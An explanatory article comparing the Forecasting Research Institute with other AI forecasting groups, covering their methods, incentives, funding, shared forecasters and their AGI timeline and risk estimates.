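# How the Forecasting Research Institute compares with other AI forecasting organizations

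## What does each organization do, and how does it produce a forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects numerical forecasts on hard questions, many of them about AI, and studies which ways of asking produce trustworthy answers. It was founded by Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist whose tournaments made forecasting skill measurable, along with Josh Rosenberg, now its chief executive, and several others. It launched publicly at the end of 2022. In its launch announcement, FRI said it was founded because early research had set a rigorous standard for accuracy under clean experimental conditions but had left open how to handle very unlikely events, outcomes decades away, and topics too complex for a single question. Most of what people want to know about advanced AI involves at least one of these problems.

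Good Judgment Inc., Metaculus, Epoch AI, AI Impacts and Samotsvety also publish numbers that readers often compare with FRI's. The numbers look alike, but the organizations use very different methods to produce them.

### Three basic concepts

A superforecaster is someone with a top accuracy record in the Good Judgment Project or on Good Judgment Open. The Good Judgment Project was Tetlock's entry in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran in the early 2010s. The top 2% of its forecasters in a given year earned the label. Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site that still supplies new superforecasters. The questions in both were mostly geopolitical and short-term, such as who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would stand, or whether protests would break out. The label is therefore good evidence of skill at forecasting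 a year or two ahead, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI in 2050.

The median forecast is the middle one, with half the group above it and half below. Forecasters like it because a few extreme answers affect it less than they affect an average. But it doesn't show how much the group disagrees, so a panel whose members all answer 20% can have a similar median to one whose answers range from 1% to 60%.

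The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

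Scoring does not work for extinction questions, however, partly because nobody would be left to collect on a correct forecast of extinction. The scores on a single question also barely differ between forecasters who disagree widely. If extinction does not occur, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast scores 0.00000001, even though the first forecaster thought extinction was a hundred times more likely.

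### The other five organizations

Good Judgment Inc. is the commercial offshoot of the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the project together, founded the company. It sells custom forecasts, a monitoring service called FutureFirst, and training. Teams of superforecasters debate a question and revise their estimates as news arrives, and the company reports a combined probability. This method suits a client with a well-defined question about next year. It works poorly for surveying what AI researchers think, because the forecasters are chosen for their track record and don't need expertise in AI.

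Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. It combines each user's latest forecast on a question into a "community prediction". For yes-or-no questions, this is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Questions can stay open for years, so the prediction keeps changing. Users decide whether to join and which questions to answer, so the community prediction on AI reflects the views of people interested in forecasting AI online. Users can also usually see the current community prediction before entering their own forecast, so a thousand forecasts provide less information than a thousand independent ones would.

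Epoch AI's work is mostly measurement. It keeps databases of AI models and the computing power used to train them, and it built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When it forecasts, it tends to use quantitative models. In its "direct approach", for example, Epoch AI starts from the known relation between computing power and a language model's prediction error, estimates how much computing power would make a model's output indistinguishable from a human expert's over long stretches of text, and then projects when developers could afford that much. Readers can inspect every assumption in such a model, but the forecast depends entirely on those assumptions and omits any consideration that the model's builders left out.

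AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, surveys published machine learning researchers about when they expect AI to reach various milestones and what outcomes they expect from it. It ran this survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with excellent records who became known through forecasting competitions around 2020 and later published AI forecasts of their own. It is unclear how active the group still is under its own name. One of its founders, Nuño Sempere, later started Sentinel, which watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe and publishes forecasters' probabilities. Sentinel is a separate organization, and its forecasts are not updates of Samotsvety's. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared Samotsvety with FRI's first tournament. The commenter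 said FRI had the advantages of a larger sample and rewards for accuracy, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and understood the technology better. Members of such a small team can reason closely together, but they can also share a blind spot that outsiders would not see in the spread of their answers.

### The XPT: a tournament built on argument

FRI's first large project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who is now FRI's research director, had applied for funding in the summer of 2021. Karger described the background on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#200*, 2024). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had just published his personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and people were citing them widely, but no one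 had asked a large group the same carefully worded questions about all these risks. FRI spent about six months on the definitions. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in population below 5,000.

The tournament drew 169 participants. Sources differ on the split, but it must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers in a post written with FRI, but the post's own table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI risk questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the XPT's "AI expert" figures are based on this group.

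Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of shorter-run questions. The work went through four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, who argued and revised again.
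4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made final changes.

At every stage, participants also wrote rationales for their forecasts, which eventually totaled more than five million words. These were meant to make the forecasts more useful to policymakers. Karger thinks a policymaker will rarely act on an unexplained number from strangers on the internet, but will listen to one that comes with a description of the mechanisms behind it.

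To reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. It also offered prizes for rationales that persuaded others. Such bonuses don't work for questions about 2100, because hardly anyone will change an answer today for ten dollars at the end of the century. For those questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which asked participants to predict the superforecasters' and the experts' answers and rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that if the target group is sensible, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer oneself.

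There is some evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers makes their own forecasts more accurate. Karger and colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions that would resolve soon. One group was unpaid, another earned money for accuracy against the real outcome, and the third earned money for predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters. Both paid groups were more accurate than the unpaid one, by about the same margin. But superforecasters are known to be good at short-run questions like these. Predicting their answers about 2100 improves accuracy only if they can forecast that far ahead, which is in doubt. The method also fails if the target is badly chosen. Karger pointed out that a person who has to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complex topic may just answer 50%.

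The XPT gives another reason for caution. Superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores than experts did, but Hadshar found that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. A high reciprocal score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the group being predicted rather than better judgment.

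Hadshar also lists incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary expert surveys, but on the long-run questions the incentives covered only some of the answers. FRI asked participants for their own beliefs and, separately, for predictions of what the two groups would answer. It paid for accuracy only on the predictions, while the figures it mainly reports, and that others usually quote, are the beliefs. Participants therefore had no more financial incentive for the XPT's headline numbers on extinction by 2100 than they would in an ordinary survey, though they had thought about them for much longer.

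The design also had more ordinary problems. Karger described the experts as a convenience sample. FRI wrote to labs, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and screened about 500 applicants. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world were already unusually open to strange ideas. Several participants complained in the same discussion. One had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the question by then. The team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and the notes were often hasty. Karger, who read the exchanges as an administrator, thought some were excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something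 neither understood. Few people changed their minds. The disagreements may run deep, or comment threads may be a bad place to settle them, and the XPT's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The XPT asked for percentages, and none of its four stages addressed the problem this poses for low probabilities. When FRI instead asked members of the public to give extinction risks as odds ("one in so many"), their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would exceed many of the differences people argue about.

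### LEAP: a panel built on repetition

Karger concluded from the dropouts that FRI could skip the four months of debate and send busy experts a survey, and perhaps another one later, since people's forecasts had hardly changed between the first stage and the last. He also admired that AI Impacts starts from a defined list of researchers, which lets a reader know whom the answers might represent, and wished the XPT had done the same. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025, has both features.

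*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts include 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. To reach the experts a policymaker would be most likely to call, FRI drew up lists from citation counts, top-rated conference papers, contributions to leading models, attendance at economics conferences and the staff pages of policy institutes. It then widened the lists to about 4,000 names and let invitees recommend colleagues. FRI recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc.

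Fewer than one in ten people on the widened lists joined the panel, and they were not a random sample. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the original list and 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of respondents. FRI corrects for this by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups, which barely changed the headline results. That is somewhat reassuring, but the correction assumes that the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't.

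Forecasters receive a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month, for at least three years. Each question comes with background data and the exact rules FRI will use to settle it. When the answer is a quantity, forecasters give a median, a 25th percentile and a 75th percentile. This lets FRI separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. In the first three surveys, each accounted for about half of the total variation.

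Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. There are also prizes for accuracy and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts were again harder to retain, with 23% fewer completing the second survey than the first, though the drop from the second to the third was only 4%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey.

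LEAP should be particularly good at showing how the same people change their minds over time, but it has only begun to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first survey to repeat a question from the opening round. Panelists never debate, so their early answers are closer to independent opinions than the XPT's final ones were. Later answers will be somewhat less independent, since FRI publishes the results and wants participants to compare themselves with the others.

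Some LEAP questions can't be settled by an outside fact, so FRI settles them by asking the panel. One asks what share of panelists will decide, in 2030, that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. This forecast is one of the panel's most quotable numbers, and FRI first reported it as a probability. Readers objected, because a panelist who answers 30% for "rapid" is predicting that 30% of the panel will choose it, not that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The answer also doesn't show how confident the panelist is in that prediction. FRI changed its wording in response.

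### The AI Impacts survey: breadth over depth

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. It found 20,066 email addresses and received 2,778 responses in two weeks of October 2023, or 15% of the addresses that worked. After a pilot comparing paid with unpaid invitations, AI Impacts offered everyone a flat $50, with no reward for accuracy. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, but seniority made little difference to how many feared an extremely bad outcome.

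Its central question asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those who got the question gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions produce three pairs of a year and a probability for each person. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages all the curves, and publishes the year at which the average crosses 50%. That year may not match any respondent's own answer. LEAP's "median expert" summarizes opinions differently, so the two methods can give different results even when the underlying opinions are the same.

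The AI Impacts survey is by far the largest regular survey of AI researchers that bears on these questions, but respondents spend only a few minutes on each one. Each person also gets a random subset of the questions, so 1,714 people answered on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far fewer answered many of the others. The answers depend heavily on wording. Some respondents were instead asked about the full automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, and they put it decades later. Respondents don't discuss or revisit their answers, so the survey has little chance of catching an inconsistency like that. AI Impacts also draws a fresh sample each time, so a shift between surveys combines changes of opinion with changes in who responded.

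The table sets the designs side by side.

| | Who answers | Selection | Deliberation | Pay and scoring | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT (FRI) | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Invitations through networks, then screening | Yes, in teams over months | Short-run accuracy, reciprocal scoring, persuasive rationales | Four stages in 2022, none since |
| LEAP (FRI) | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 of the public | Lists of prominent experts, plus referrals | None | Fee per survey, prizes for accuracy and rationales | New questions about monthly, some repeats |
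| AI Impacts survey | 2,778 machine learning researchers | All authors at six venues with a findable address | None | Flat $50 | New samples in 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| Good Judgment Inc. | Superforecasters | Accuracy record | Yes, in teams | Paid work, with accuracy scores | While a question is open |
| Metaculus | Any registered user | Self-selection | Optional, in comments | Points, some prize money | At any time |
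| Samotsvety | A small team | Forecasting record and invitation | Yes, closely | Mainly reputation | Occasional |
| Epoch AI | Researchers and their models | Staff hiring | Internal | No reward tied to forecasts | When data or models change |

### The gap FRI means to fill

Rosenberg argues for FRI's approach by pointing to weaknesses in prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In his experience, decision-makers find conditional forecasts most useful, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled cyberattack, but markets have no good way to collect them. Markets also give traders little incentive to forecast events that are very unlikely or decades away, and they encourage traders to keep their reasoning private. The experts whom governments already trust do not usually join forecasting websites, and officials find it awkward to cite the people who do. FRI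 instead pays relevant experts directly to forecast alongside people with forecasting track records.

This argument applies more strongly to betting markets than to Metaculus, which hosts conditional and very long-range questions and lets users explain their forecasts at length. But Metaculus cannot report what 68 economists think, because it does not know which of its users are economists. Good Judgment Inc. knows and has tested its forecasters, but few of them are specialists a ministry would consult.

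Rosenberg prefers to judge FRI's worth by comparing it with Epoch AI and Our World in Data, which produce measurements for anyone to use, or with policy think tanks. FRI and Epoch have a similar purpose, since both publish reference numbers whose benefits are diffuse and hard to trace. They are less alike in the evidence they provide. Epoch mainly records what has already happened to chips, models and test scores, while FRI records what people believe will happen, so even its most careful work is limited by the accuracy of those beliefs.

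Rosenberg concedes much of this. He thinks forecasting works best alongside detailed research reports that lay out the arguments, which do not yet exist for many topics. He has also found fewer industry and policy experts who believe transformative AI is imminent than he expected. This leaves FRI's panels short of the people whose predictions most need testing, and he plans to recruit more of them.

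## Which funders and forecasters do they share, and does it matter?

Philanthropic funding lets FRI pay busy experts. Its largest known backer is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving has also paid four of the other five organizations.

### The money

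Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* describes the largest award, a pair of grants in February 2025 for research on forecasting methods, existential risks and early warning signs. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* lists most of the Metaculus money. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* quotes the funder's announcement.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a second shared funder. It evaluates applications on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and a few other donors. It has recommended grants to Metaculus, Epoch AI and AI Impacts, but lists none to FRI, Good Judgment Inc. or Samotsvety.

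| Organization | Grant or contract | Amount | Date | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | General support, over three years | $6,305,675 | December 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | AI expert panel, over two years | $1,071,000 | October 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | General support, over three years | $10,080,000 | February 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| FRI | Four smaller awards | $385,000 in total | Various | Open Philanthropy |
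| Metaculus | Platform and services | $5,500,000 | 2022 | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | Platform | $3,000,000 | April 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | Platform | $2,750,000 | April 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | General support | $750,000 | 2025 | SFF |
| Epoch AI | General support, over two years | $4,132,488 | February 2025 | Open Philanthropy |
| Epoch AI | General support | $600,000 | 2024 | SFF |
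| Epoch AI | General support | $646,000 | 2026 | SFF |
| AI Impacts | Six grants, including $345,000 for its 2023 survey | $1,511,893 in total | 2016–2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | General support in six rounds | $1,671,000 in total | 2019–2026 | SFF |
| Good Judgment Inc. | COVID-19 forecasts | $75,500 | March 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
| Good Judgment Inc. | Review of a report on AI risk | $231,000 | After March 2020 | Open Philanthropy |
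| Good Judgment Inc. | Bird flu forecasts | $150,000 | February 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Samotsvety | None found | – | – | – |

FRI's total of about $17.8 million is the largest in the table, though the table leaves out a grant that Epoch AI received in April 2023. Good Judgment Inc. differs from the rest because Coefficient Giving bought specific forecasts from it as a client and did not fund its general operations.

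Neither funder appears to have made a grant to Samotsvety under its own name. Sentinel, Nuño Sempere's separate organization, received $131,000 through SFF in 2024. By November 2025 it had raised $700,000 of its roughly $1.6 million budget, according to rai and NunoSempere (2025) in *Sentinel*.

The two funders partly overlap. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor in SFF's 2026 round, and $542,000 of the $646,000 recommended for Epoch AI that year comes from Moskovitz. Tallinn has also given more than $3 million since 2024 to the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario.

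### The end of the Forecasting Fund

On March 30, 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which had supported platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to use forecasts in high-stakes decisions. Coefficient Giving had offered $8–10 million in its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help with forecasting and reasoning, but in a note added on February 25, it warned applicants that the wind-down would mean fewer grants than planned.

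No dedicated fund replaced it. Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. EA Funds, a separate grantmaker, has announced a Transformative AI Fund that will also consider funding forecasting work.

FRI has some time to adjust. Its 2025 general support will last until early 2028 if it runs for the full three years from the award date. But the two-year grant for LEAP would have run out in October 2026. FRI intends to keep the panel going until at least mid-2028, so it needs either a renewal or some of the general support to pay for it.

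The closure may affect which subjects get funded more than the total amount of funding. Coefficient Giving's AI risk program had already paid for LEAP, Epoch AI and AI Impacts. Now that forecasting projects have to compete with other work on AI, FRI and Epoch AI look better placed to get funding than a general platform like Metaculus.

### Should philanthropists pay for forecasting at all?

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay, argues for ending this support altogether. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, and so would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

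The author estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, but sees no result comparable to the movement's success in getting hens out of cages and saving lives through malaria programs. The author argues that if forecasts were so valuable, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and tools. On this view, the funding continues because people in the movement enjoy forecasting as a game, and the enjoyment feels like productive work.

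The $100 million figure is rough. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, objected that it had never received the "millions" the essay credited to it, and the author promised a correction. The complaint about platforms applies more to Metaculus than to FRI, whose main projects pay people to answer questions.

Rosenberg replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models grow more capable, and had advised senior US national security officials. But he admitted that he could not share many of the details, because much of this work is confidential. FRI has shown its funders more of the evidence, but nobody else can use it to judge the claim. He also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of what he once hoped.

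His most concrete public example involves the XPT, whose participants expected AI systems to reach near-perfect scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better benchmarks, so it did affect a decision, though one made by FRI's own main funder. Open Philanthropy reported that FRI itself received $100,000 to work with Jacob Steinhardt's lab on a test of AI forecasting. The money came through a call for benchmark proposals, possibly the same one.

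Rosenberg also pointed to citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers. These citations show that people use FRI's numbers, but not that the numbers improved any decision, since wrong forecasts can also be influential.

On the public evidence, the critic is right that nobody has demonstrated large benefits. Rosenberg's argument about the future is stronger. Thoughtful people disagree widely about what AI will do by 2030, and governments will soon want to know whose judgment to trust. They can find out only if someone records the competing forecasts beforehand. This is a good reason to fund some forecasting, though it doesn't tell us how much to spend.

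### The people

Tetlock is the clearest personal link. He co-founded both Good Judgment Inc. and FRI and has served as FRI's chief scientist, according to Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, supported Philip Tetlock before FRI existed. Its *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* explains a $500,000 grant made in March 2016, after staff saw him describe a project on Twitter and asked whether he needed money. One of his ideas at the time was a series of "adversarial collaboration tournaments", in which experts on both sides of a polarized issue would write forecasting questions and answer them. The XPT later applied a similar idea to human extinction. The funder called the grant speculative and described it mainly as open-ended support for someone who had done impressive work.

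FRI and Good Judgment Inc. also draw on the same pool of superforecasters. LEAP recruited its superforecasters through the company, and those in the XPT qualified by the same routes as the company's own. The pool grows slowly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, only the top handful of forecasters on the company's public site have joined since the original tournaments ended in 2015. The two organizations' superforecaster estimates therefore come from one small population, and some people may well appear in both samples.

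This matters for AI because Good Judgment Inc. has forecast AI risk too. Open Philanthropy hired the company to have superforecasters review a report by Joe Carlsmith, one of the funder's analysts, on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. The reviewers gave their own answers to the report's questions. They also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how likely it was to cause extinction or permanently limit humanity's potential. If their answers resemble those of the XPT's superforecasters, much of the agreement could come from the shared pool of forecasters rather than from a second organization independently reaching the same view.

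Samotsvety's ties are harder to trace because grant records list organizations, not individual forecasters, so they don't show which members have worked for FRI, Metaculus, Epoch AI or the AI Futures Project. Even one shared member would matter in such a small team, since one person in a team of ten supplies a tenth of its forecasts, compared with less than 2% for one of LEAP's 60 superforecasters.

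A Swift Centre staff member confirmed that the centre's forecasters had worked on the AI Futures Project's AI 2027. Forecasters from any of these groups can also contribute to Metaculus's community prediction.

### Why two panels from one pool are worth less than two

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared pool of forecasters matters. Suppose a panel's forecast can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The whole pool may lean the wrong way, typically by 6 percentage points, because its members read the same arguments and learned the same habits. The choice of panel members also adds a random error, typically of 3 points. Because the squares of unrelated errors add, one panel's typical error is √(6² + 3²) = √45, or about 6.7 points.

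Averaging that panel with a second one from the same pool shrinks only the random part of the error, so the typical error falls by 5%, to √(36 + 9/2), or about 6.4 points. If the second panel comes from a separate pool with an unrelated lean, averaging shrinks both parts, and the typical error falls by 29%, to √(45/2), or about 4.7 points.

If the errors of two equally accurate panels have a correlation of ρ, the pair is worth 2/(1 + ρ) independent panels. In the example, ρ is 36/45, or 0.8, so the two panels from one pool are worth about 1.1 independent panels. If the same people give the same answers in both panels, ρ is 1 and the second panel adds nothing.

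How strongly these organizations' errors are correlated is unknown. Superforecasters in the XPT predicted one another's forecasts well, which suggests that their errors are substantially correlated. But correlation isn't always a sign of poor forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that shared information were more accurate than a simple combination of the same people's separate forecasts. Discussion can therefore make each panel more accurate while making panels that talk to one another less independent.

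But disagreement within a shared pool is unusually informative. With the same numbers, two panels from one pool should typically differ by about 4 points, because their common lean cancels out, while panels from separate pools should differ by more than 9. A 12-point gap would be unremarkable between separate pools, but between two groups of superforecasters it would be surprising, and probably due to a difference in question wording or procedure.

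### What a shared funder can influence

Sharing a funder is a different problem from sharing forecasters, because Coefficient Giving has far more influence over which questions people are paid to answer than over their answers. It doesn't make the forecasts, and a panelist competing for an accuracy prize gains nothing by pleasing it. Its LEAP grant was for forecasts of AI capabilities, adoption and economic impacts. It hoped its Metaculus grants would improve forecasts on AI and pandemics, two of its own priorities, and it chose Good Judgment Inc.'s questions on power-seeking AI directly from a report by its own analyst. The number of organizations forecasting AI catastrophe is therefore not independent evidence that the subject deserves attention.

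Funding could still affect the answers indirectly if the organizations recruit from their funder's social circles. This may be why LEAP has a surplus of people with ties to effective altruism, though FRI's reweighting suggests that the surplus made little difference to the answers.

There is also good evidence that shared funding has not made the organizations' estimates converge. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with FRI and with advice from Epoch AI's staff, compares the XPT's forecasts with the default assumptions in Epoch AI's model. One assumption is the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Epoch AI's range was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, so the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5 each year. The superforecasters' range was 0.09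 to 0.2, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. The two ranges don't overlap, even though the superforecasters' was a 90% interval and Epoch AI's only an 80% one.

They differed even more on spending. Epoch AI assumed that spending on training would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' figures ranged from 6% to 11% and the experts' from 6% to 20%. Over ten years, Epoch AI's lowest rate would multiply spending by about 19, while the superforecasters' highest would not quite triple it. Because FRI and Epoch AI reach their numbers so differently, agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between FRI's superforecasters and Good Judgment Inc.'s.

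Having people in common hasn't prevented public disputes either. Good Judgment Inc. has criticized FRI's ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, despite supplying FRI with forecasters and sharing a co-founder with it. Rosenberg notes that some Epoch AI researchers think leading economists are badly wrong about AI's near-term effects. FRI surveys those economists anyway, partly so that governments can later check who was right.

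## How do FRI's timelines and risk estimates compare with the others'?

FRI's panels expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades later than Metaculus users do, and its superforecasters give AI a much lower chance of causing human extinction than AI experts do. Several other gaps shrink or disappear when the comparison uses similar questions from similar dates, though in one case two groups disagreed even though they gave the same year.

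### The dates in late 2022

Late 2022 is the best time to compare, because several groups gave dates within a few months of one another. Forecasters in the XPT predicted when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test whose judges try hard to expose the machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from 100 hours of play or less. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered. Both groups were very uncertain, and the superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120.

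When the XPT closed on October 31, 2022, Metaculus had two AGI questions open. Its forecasts were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger one, which also requires robotic skills such as assembling a model car from instructions. The XPT's conditions are harder to meet than the weaker question's and easier than the stronger one's, so Metaculus users would presumably have chosen a date between those years. That is at least 20 years before the superforecasters' date and at least six before the AI experts'. Differences in definition or timing can't explain this gap, so it must come from who answered and how they made their forecasts.

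The 2022 AI Impacts survey also gave 2060, but for HLMI, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Someone who expects HLMI in 2060 should expect the XPT's four abilities well before then. The machine learning researchers therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters, even though both groups' date was 2060.

Hadshar's post also compares the superforecasters' forecasts with the inputs to a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train "transformative" AI, meaning software with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's own inputs gave a 46% chance by 2050, and replacing some of them with the superforecasters' forecasts lowered it to about 20%. The definition and the rest of the model stayed the same, so the whole difference comes from expectations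 about inputs such as spending on training.

Samotsvety (2023) seems even further from FRI. In January 2023, eight of its forecasters gave an average chance of AGI of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who can consult experts. The year by which each gave AGI a 50% chance averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. The most similar XPT question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The XPT's superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

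Samotsvety and the XPT forecasters nearly agreed about the century as a whole but disagreed about the next few decades. Part of the disagreement is due to timing, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts. Before the release, Samotsvety had forecast 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100, which was much closer to the XPT forecast.

### The dates now

Most of these dates have since moved earlier, though not steadily. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for Metaculus's stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By late October 2025, it had moved later, to June 2033, while the forecast for the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* by Anthony (2020), was October 2027. The forecast for the stronger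 question is now April 15, 2030.

Individual forecasters changed their timelines in a similar way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked a group of prominent forecasters and found that nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050,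 and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. A footnote to FRI's announcement sets a higher bar, describing AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The longer definition is probably the one to use.

Other groups expect very capable AI much sooner. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

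In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the post's main evidence, an estimate of how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research, concerns only the automation of AI research. It does not show how quickly such AI would then match top experts in every other field. These early dates are also not independent, because Eli Lifland took part in Samotsvety's 2023 forecast and Metaculus's page lists the AI Futures post among the reasons to expect AGI sooner.

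| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Who answered | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | October 2022 | One system with four abilities | 32–34 superforecasters | 2060 |
| XPT | October 2022 | Same | 9 AI experts | 2046 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | October 2022 | Easier tests than the XPT's | Registered users | 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2022 | Harder tests, including robotics | Registered users | 2040 |
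| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | HLMI (every task) | Machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Turing test against a top-5% human with expert help | 8 forecasters | 2041 (average) |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI (every task) | 1,714 machine learning researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Full automation of all occupations | 774 machine learning researchers | 2116 |
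| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | Experts | 2050 if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Same | Superforecasters | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
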